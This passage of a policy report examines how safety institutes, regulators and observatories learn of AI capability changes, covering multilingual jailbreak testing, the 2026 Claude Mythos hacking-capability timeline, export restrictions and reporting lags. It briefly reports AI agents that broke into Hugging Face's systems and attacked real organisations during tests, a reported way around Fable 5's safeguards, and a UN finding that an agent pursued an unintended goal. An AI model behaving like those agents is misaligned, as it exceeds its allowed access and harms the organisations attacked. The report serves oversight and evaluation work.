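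For the second exercise, participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm.

Participants also compared human marking of the answers with marking by another language model, which testers often use because human markers are slow and expensive. The two sometimes disagreed, and the model's reliability as a marker varied between languages, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose a model gives ten harmful answers out of 100 in both English and Telugu. If the marking model detects nine of the English ones but only five of the Telugu ones, the tested model will wrongly look safer in Telugu.

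Human markers don't always agree either. An answer might begin with a refusal and then give half the instructions, and markers need a rule for whether that counts as harmful. A literal translation can also cause problems, because an American question about tax fraud may make little sense in Kenya. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human markers, and more thorough checks of the prompts given to marking models.

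The number of prompts was another limit. Spread evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, 6,000 prompts come to about 120 for each combination. If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The exercise could reveal large weaknesses in a language, but it couldn't reliably rank languages with similar results.

In the third exercise, the participants focused more on how to test agents than on the scores. An agent takes many steps, so a tester has to decide whether to assess only the outcome or the steps as well. For example, an agent asked to pay a fraudulent invoice may fail because it clicked the wrong button. A tester who recorded only the outcome would count this as a success for safety, even though the agent didn't recognise the fraud and a more capable agent with the same judgement would have paid.

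NIST reports that the network has since published a list of key practices for measuring AI and a set of open questions. The list is a useful step towards comparable results, but it doesn't require members to run the same tests or publish on the same date.

### What testing in English can miss

The American centre's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows why the choice of language matters. The centre asked the model questions about politically sensitive subjects and measured how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The share was about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very small in Spanish and Arabic. If the centre had tested only in English, it would have found the model relatively uncensored.

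The same could happen with safeguards. A model might refuse to write a fake bank message in English but write it in Kiswahili. A British or American tester might miss the failure, and Kenya's bank regulator could learn about it from customers who had lost money. The network's second exercise made a good start by covering ten languages, but it left out Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian, which together have well over a billion speakers.

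Language probably matters less for some of the capabilities that worry governments most, such as hacking. The flaws in ExploitBench are the same whatever language the attacker speaks, and a model that can exploit them in English has the skill even if it follows instructions badly in Telugu. An English-language test can therefore give every country useful warning. For fraud, political persuasion and advice to people in crisis, much of the harm depends on how convincingly a model writes to a particular person, so regulators need tests in the languages that people in their country use.

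## Claude Mythos, April to September 2026: who learned of its hacking ability, and when

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. Observatories, safety institutes and regulators all had some chance to notice this change, and official statements and news reports show when each did.

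Anthropic's staff knew first. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, employees began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to check for hacking and other risks. The public heard of the model through an accidental leak. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Leak Triggers Cybersecurity Risks and Stock Market Fallout* (2026), a 27 March entry in the incident monitor, attributes the leak to human error in configuring a system.

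Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so some private companies knew more about its hacking ability than most of the world's regulators.

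| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 27 March | First entry in the OECD's incident monitor, about the leak |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes test results |
| 6 May | The EU AI Office tells the European Parliament that it has no access |
| 13 May | The British institute publishes results for a stronger checkpoint |
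| 1 June | News breaks of an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | The US restricts foreign access to Mythos |
| 30 June | The US lifts the restriction |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

### Britain: figures within a week

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the first public government figures on the model's hacking ability, six days after the announcement. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) dates the results to 13 April, although its headline wrongly calls the institute a regulator.

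In the simpler of the institute's two kinds of test, a model has to break into a self-contained target. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times its limit for estimating time horizons.

The other kind of test simulates a whole attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack a power station's controls.

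A month later these figures were out of date. On 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic hadn't announced a new model or changed the name, and the institute concluded that large gains don't always require a new release.

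Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain. Even if both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed that simulation before.

Anthropic's partners may already have had the newer checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger version that partners received on 7 April, and reports that the stronger one completed Cooling Tower. If Epoch AI has matched the versions correctly, the institute's April results understated the abilities of a model that about 50 organisations were already using, and a ministry that relied on those results would have underestimated Mythos for a month. Early access is therefore less useful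 if the developer doesn't also send the final version before release.

### Washington: early warning, uneven access

The US government knew about Mythos before the announcement. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, who in 2021 had proposed that governments monitor AI, as saying "the government has to know about this stuff".

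By 10 April the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of major banks to an emergency meeting, according to the OECD's *US Officials Warn Banks of AI Model 'Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). British financial regulators also convened banks, as the OECD's *US and UK Regulators Warn Banks of AI Model Mythos' Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) records. The British institute did not publish its figures until 13 April, so the banks had to rely on Anthropic's claims and whatever officials had learned privately.

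US government agencies had unequal access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it by 21 April, and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, had received only a briefing. It knew what Anthropic claimed but could not check those claims or use the model to look for flaws. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that by then people without permission had used Mythos through a contractor.

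Politics made wider access harder. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", yet Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was negotiating to bring Mythos into other agencies. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported that the heads of IT at federal agencies got briefings on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and that members of the House Homeland Security Committee got one in mid-May. By 24 June CISA was testing Mythos, according to The Next Web (2026), which also described a dispute over a trial attack on classified American networks. By one account Mythos had needed hours instead of weeks, but the attack was an exercise and not evidence of a real breach.

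American taxpayers had to wait until July for their own government's figures, which appeared in the testing centre's report on GLM-5.2.

### The export restriction

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to SecurityWeek (2026). A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public.

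On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to comply.

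The immediate cause seems to have been a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method used to find only a few minor, already public flaws, and said that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Cybersecurity News (2026) traces the government's concern to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. The officials had known about Mythos's hacking ability for at least two months, so the possibility that ordinary users could reach it probably changed their minds.

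On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted organisations (Reddie, 2026), and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The 18-day episode showed that Washington could cut off an allied government's access to a model within hours, without publishing any evidence.

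### Brussels: five months to a first test

The EU had an AI law and a regulator, but in April it had no access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said at the hearing that talks with the company had not led to access.

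Sioli also said that the Office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos, and that other models would soon have them. The Office must have based this on Anthropic's documents and other people's tests. The regulator therefore knew about the change by early May, but it couldn't check Anthropic's account or try the model on European software. Norway's Centre for AI Security and Safety did similar desk research on the next generation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's, to see how open and checkable the reporting was. It doesn't evaluate the models directly.

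In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access, and Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to meet Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on how the agency would keep the model secure. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source as saying that access had "not yet been confirmed".

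On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer still hadn't led to real access "following a US government export ban", in the words of MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). It promised to step up its talks with Anthropic.

The restriction explains only part of the delay. Eight weeks had already passed between the announcement and the offer, and the restriction was in force for 18 of the 101 days between 1 June and 10 September. It may have delayed the talks for longer than that, for instance if Anthropic wanted to be sure Washington wouldn't object again. But ENISA waited ten more weeks after the restriction ended, and neither side seems to have explained why.

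When the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model, the agency had the three-month-old Mythos 5. It did not have access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that nobody had said exactly which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because two checkpoints with the same name performed differently in the British tests.

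ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI had been courting the Commission since May, when George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to offer it access to a new model with hacking skills. OpenAI also had less to lose than Anthropic from giving one more organisation access, because GPT-6 Astra was on public release and Mythos 5 wasn't.

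### What the observatories recorded

The OECD's incident monitor was one of the first public sources to mention Mythos, in an entry on the March leak. The entry is hard to use because its summary mentions "real-world misuse attempts by hacking groups", but the explanation below it classes the event as a hazard, since nobody had reported harm.

The monitor gained at least 14 more entries about Mythos between 7 and 25 April. They overlap heavily, and some mix the model with other matters:

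- OECD's *Anthropic's AI Model Claude Mythos Raises Security Concerns and Reveals Emotional Mechanisms* (2026), dated 7 April, combines the announcement with research on how emotion-like states influence Claude's behaviour.
- OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), from the same day, joins it to the accidental publication of code from a different Anthropic product.
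- OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026), dated 19 April, misspells the model's name, so a search for "Mythos" could miss it.

The voting system worked fairly well on the announcement itself. OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) lists 21 articles in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The language model labelled 14 of them as hazards, five as complementary information and two as incidents. One of the incident labels was based on the odd idea that a flaw does harm as soon as somebody discovers it. The entry was classified as a hazard because most of the articles had that label.

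None of the entries' summaries includes the British institute's results. The closest is OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), dated 12 April, whose explanation mentions "a high success rate" in tests but gives no number. On 13 May, when the institute published its results for the stronger checkpoint, the monitor added OECD's *AI Systems Accelerate Cybersecurity Risks and Real-World Incidents* (2026). It describes Mythos and GPT-5.5 as rapidly advancing, but gives no figures and doesn't mention that Mythos Preview had a new version. An official who followed only the monitor would have learned very early that people were worried about Mythos, but not how capable it was or that it had improved.

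The entries are more useful as a record of what governments did. OECD's *ECB Warns Banks of Cybersecurity Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), dated 15 April, shows that the European Central Bank was gathering information and urging banks to check their preparations three weeks before the AI Office spoke to Parliament. OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026), dated 8 May, records that Japan was still negotiating for access and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy. A safety institute's findings can also reach the monitor if newspapers report them. In August, OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) covered the British institute's disclosures about agents that attacked real organisations during tests.

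The OECD's capability indicators did not reflect Mythos, because the published ratings still dated from November 2024. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which came out seven weeks after the announcement, was about jobs. The European AI Observatory had apparently published nothing. Only about 50 organisations were using the model, so surveys of uptake had no realistic chance of detecting it.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

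Some experts suspected Anthropic of using fear as advertising. The law firm Stephenson Harwood recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous for general release, a judgment that now seems overcautious. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which is a way to use that flaw. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Mythos was a leap in both skills. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that whether it was a leap depended on the skill.

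For exploits, the evidence supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is more certain than the size of its lead over GPT-5.5. The index includes the British institute's tests and some of the developers' own, so it isn't entirely independent of either.

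The review also explains why reasonable people disagreed. Some early comparisons used the weaker internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI counted publicly registered flaws from 21 organisations and found that serious ones were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos, and if a company searches its code ten times as hard, it will find more flaws even with last year's model.

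Two other results support the sceptics. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new types of flaw. Overall, Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was probably in showing which ones were real and serious.

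The British institute tested Mythos Preview on undefended simulated networks, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

Anthropic's central claim therefore holds up better than the sceptics expected, but only in part. The advance in exploits was large enough to justify warning the banks. A regulator would still have been wrong to assume that Mythos could break into any bank, or that nobody could find the same flaws without it. Fixing the flaws was arguably the more urgent problem. In mid-April, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily, and Anthropic wrote in May that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

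### Why London knew before Brussels

Anthropic was a foreign company to both Britain and the EU, so its nationality can't explain the difference between them in April. Its nationality did matter in June, when American export law cut off users everywhere, and again in September, when the British institute didn't get Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the EU received the older Mythos 5 that week.

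Legal power doesn't explain the difference either. Britain had none over Anthropic and got its results first, while the EU's enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. Those powers may have helped later. A Commission spokesperson had said in May that the EU would ensure access once it had them, if necessary, and ENISA's testing was confirmed 39 days after they began. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began, and the Commission hasn't said whether pressure led to the agreement. The clearest example of legal power was the American export letter, which reduced access.

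The most convincing explanation is that the British institute already had a working relationship with Anthropic. They had a testing agreement, and Anthropic says the institute and the American centre had tried to break the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The institute also had staff, secure systems and difficult tests ready when Mythos arrived. ENISA had to settle the terms for secure access after it received the offer. Having a safety institute wasn't enough, since Japan had one and was still negotiating in May.

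One case can't show how much the British institute's good relationship mattered, because the institute had other advantages. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States, and its institute was probably the best-equipped public testing body in the world. The relationship also proved fragile five months later, when Mythos 5.1 was withheld.

The bodies' different data sources explain what each one learned better than when it learned it. The OECD's monitor had an entry 17 days before the British institute published anything, but the institute had figures.

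Mythos was also unusually easy to notice. Anthropic wanted governments to know about it, briefed officials, published a long technical report and announced the danger to the press. If the company had kept quiet and used the model only internally, the OECD's monitor would have had nothing to collect after the leak, and the British institute would have depended on an invitation. A legal duty to notify the regulator could then matter far more than it did here. The case is therefore weak evidence against the EU's approach, which had barely begun to operate and which lawmakers designed partly for developers that disclose less than Anthropic.

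## How long a capability change takes to reach policymakers

Britain's AI Security Institute published test results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, while ENISA waited five months to start its own tests. Such a delay matters more when models are improving quickly.

### Growth during the lag

The reporting lag is the time between the date of the evidence and the date when a policymaker can read it. If a measured quantity doubles every d months and the lag is L months, the quantity has meanwhile grown by this factor:

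growth = 2^(L/d)

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months for largely software tasks. At that rate, a 12-month lag contains 12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.33 doublings, which is about a tenfold increase (2^3.33 ≈ 10). When a minister reads that AI can do one-hour tasks, the best models may already be doing ten-hour tasks.

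The British institute's two estimates for hacking, 8 months and 4.7 months, give smaller factors:

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6.5-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.5 | 10 |

The British institute took about three months to publish its 4.7-month estimate, and the OECD took about 6.5 months to publish its capability ratings. An official who reads a report later has to add the months since its publication to L.

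The formula also implies that evidence is off by a factor of two once it is one doubling time old. At METR's pace that takes 3.6 months, so no yearly report can stay within a factor of two until the next one.

Figures from 2025 fit the formula fairly well. Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors wrote in Transformer that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. That is a threefold increase in seven months, close to the 2.8-fold increase that a doubling time of 4.7 months predicts.

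### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to task length on one kind of test. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but all three are weighted towards programming and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

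AI performance on ordinary work can lag far behind the trend in METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to use the formula for office jobs. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a model can check for itself whether an exploit works.

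Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete aren't equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

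The formula also assumes steady growth, so it gives too low a figure if the pace picks up during the lag. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts METR's doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time seems to be one of METR's more robust numbers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changes by more than 10%. But even a 10% error turns the factor of ten into anything from 8 to 13.

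Finally, a tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times as much harm, which also depends on the attackers and their targets.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the independent experts who write it control its content. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), including an advisory panel to which 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member. The British institute helps run the secretariat.

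Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The panel, companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers then read a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations.

Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and it came out on 29 January 2025 (publication date from the blog intltechventures, 2025). Eight weeks is quick for a document with so many reviewers, but in that time OpenAI announced early results for o3, too late for the text to cover them. The model did much better than any earlier one on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note about o3 and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

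The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses evidence published before December 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026, again a lag of about two months, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The wait between editions added much more delay than the writing did. The day before the second edition appeared, the evidence in the first was 14 months old. If task lengths doubled every 4.7 months, they would have grown about eightfold in that time.

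The team added its Key Updates to shorten this wait. In the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks. The update came out on 15 October 2025, and its newest dated evidence was from August.

The lag between evidence and publication was therefore about the same as for a full edition, but readers got newer evidence in the middle of the year. Between the two editions, the update cut the average age of the team's latest published evidence on capabilities from about eight months to about five, and the maximum from 14 months to 10. The update covered fewer subjects than a full edition, so readers still had to wait for the next edition for evidence on the rest.

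This improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management, and no update on capabilities appears to have followed in 2026. The newest evidence in the series was therefore a year old by early December 2026, which is the 12-month case in the table above.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that agents could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate and on a newer set of tasks, so the two figures don't form a single trend.

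### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established a second international group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel covers only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before governments began a conference on AI governance in Geneva. According to the report's page, the next annual report is due in time for a conference in New York in May 2027.

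In July the UN panel estimated that the complexity of AI's tasks doubles every four to seven months, or grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 a year (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). METR's November figure was already outside this range. If METR's pace continues and the panel publishes no new estimate before May, task lengths will by then have grown about sevenfold since July.

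The panel can publish sooner in response to an incident. On 21 September it released its first "thematic brief", about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates that attack to July, so the brief took between seven and 12 weeks. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the panel's conclusion that three conditions for losing control of AI had coincided in a real system: a goal its makers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

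### Fixed dates and triggers

The main publications on AI capabilities and their effects have very different lags. For tests of a single model, the lag in this table starts at the model's announcement or release.

| Output | Date of newest evidence | Publication | Lag | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | Date of the news story | Continuous | Days | Event |
| British tests of Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 days | Event |
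| US and British tests of Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Event |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 8 weeks | Schedule |
| First Key Update | August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 6 to 11 weeks | Pace of change |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 9 weeks | Schedule |
| British trends report | October 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 7 to 11 weeks | No fixed date |
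| UN brief on the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 7 to 12 weeks | Event |
| British doubling time for hacking | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | No fixed date |
| OECD capability ratings | November 2024 | 3 June 2025 | 6.5 months | No fixed date |
| OECD survey of workers who use AI | Early 2022 | March 2023 | About a year | No fixed date |
| OECD exposure measure | Probably November 2024 | 26 May 2026 | 18 months | No fixed date |

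The fastest outputs all respond to an event, such as a news story or a new model. The UN's brief also responded to an event, but it took about as long as a full edition of the International AI Safety Report.

Fixed reporting dates have their own advantages. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before an AI summit, in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, when ministers had a practical reason to read them. A fixed date also makes experts look for changes when nothing has gone wrong, whereas triggered reporting depends on somebody noticing the trigger. Anthropic didn't announce the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so a body that reacts only to announcements would have missed it.

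Relying on triggers also favours dramatic events. When AI agents break into a company, a UN brief follows within weeks, but if models become slightly better at designing viruses every month, no single event prompts anyone to write one.

A government could avoid this problem by asking its safety institute for a new report each time the measured time horizon had doubled since the last one. That would mean one or two reports a year if the horizon doubled every 8 months, and three or four if it doubled every 3.6 months. The institute would have to test models continuously and keep adding harder tasks, because a saturated test would never trigger a report.

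### What speed costs

Fast publication leaves less time for review. The UN panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The press release repeats a sentence almost word for word in one member's comment. That slip is harmless, but a wrong number in a brief for heads of government might do harm.

Warning policymakers quickly also produces more false alarms. Suppose an institute runs a quick test on 40 new models and checkpoints a year, and two of them have made a dangerous leap. The test detects 90% of real leaps but also raises an alarm for 10% of the other models. In an average year the institute will issue 1.8 correct warnings and 3.8 false ones, so about two in three warnings will be wrong. If it repeats the test independently and warns only when both tests raise an alarm, about one in five warnings will be wrong. But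 the repeat takes time, and the institute will miss 19% of real leaps instead of 10%. After a few false alarms, regulators may stop acting on the institute's warnings.

The newest estimates are often the least certain. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

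The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At METR's latest pace, models take 13 months to improve that much, so the uncertainty in a new estimate can be as large as a year's improvement. A new estimate is still more useful to a regulator who sees the whole interval, because the true value probably lies within it, while a precise figure from last year is almost certainly too low. It is less useful in a political argument, where opponents can quote 5 hours and supporters 66.

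### The case for slow, agreed reports

Governments are more likely to accept a report that their own experts helped review. The advisory panel for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report included members nominated by the United States and by China. A Chinese official has obvious reasons to doubt an American evaluation of DeepSeek, but would find it harder to dismiss a report that a Chinese scientist had reviewed. The report also gives countries without a safety institute an assessment that doesn't come from a single foreign government.

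Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. He says a balance between the two has helped countries act together on climate change and biodiversity, and warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to maintain it.

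Slow review doesn't guarantee wide support, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations that nominated panel members, one fewer than the year before. The United States, home to most of the companies whose models the report covers, is not on the list.

A lag of several months does little damage for some subjects, such as employment. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for junior staff in occupations such as writing. Economists need years of data to settle this question, so careful review is worth the wait. The lag matters more for hacking, because a model's abilities can change between the last draft and publication.

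Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people unprotected. The UN panel also warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on a test and on what they will do if a model passes it, for instance that every country will warn its water companies within two days. An institute could then run the test in a week, and nobody would have to negotiate after the result came in. This would work only if governments trusted whoever ran the test, so they might want at least two countries' institutes to run it, as the American and British ones did with Kimi K3.

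## Capability changes that these bodies miss or do not publish

Faster reporting helps only when a public body has the evidence or can get it. Some changes in AI capabilities happen inside companies, among groups of AI agents or on unknown users' computers, where no observatory or institute monitors them. Governments learn of other changes but keep them secret.

### Models that only their developers use

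Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for outsiders to track how much AI contributes to building its successors.

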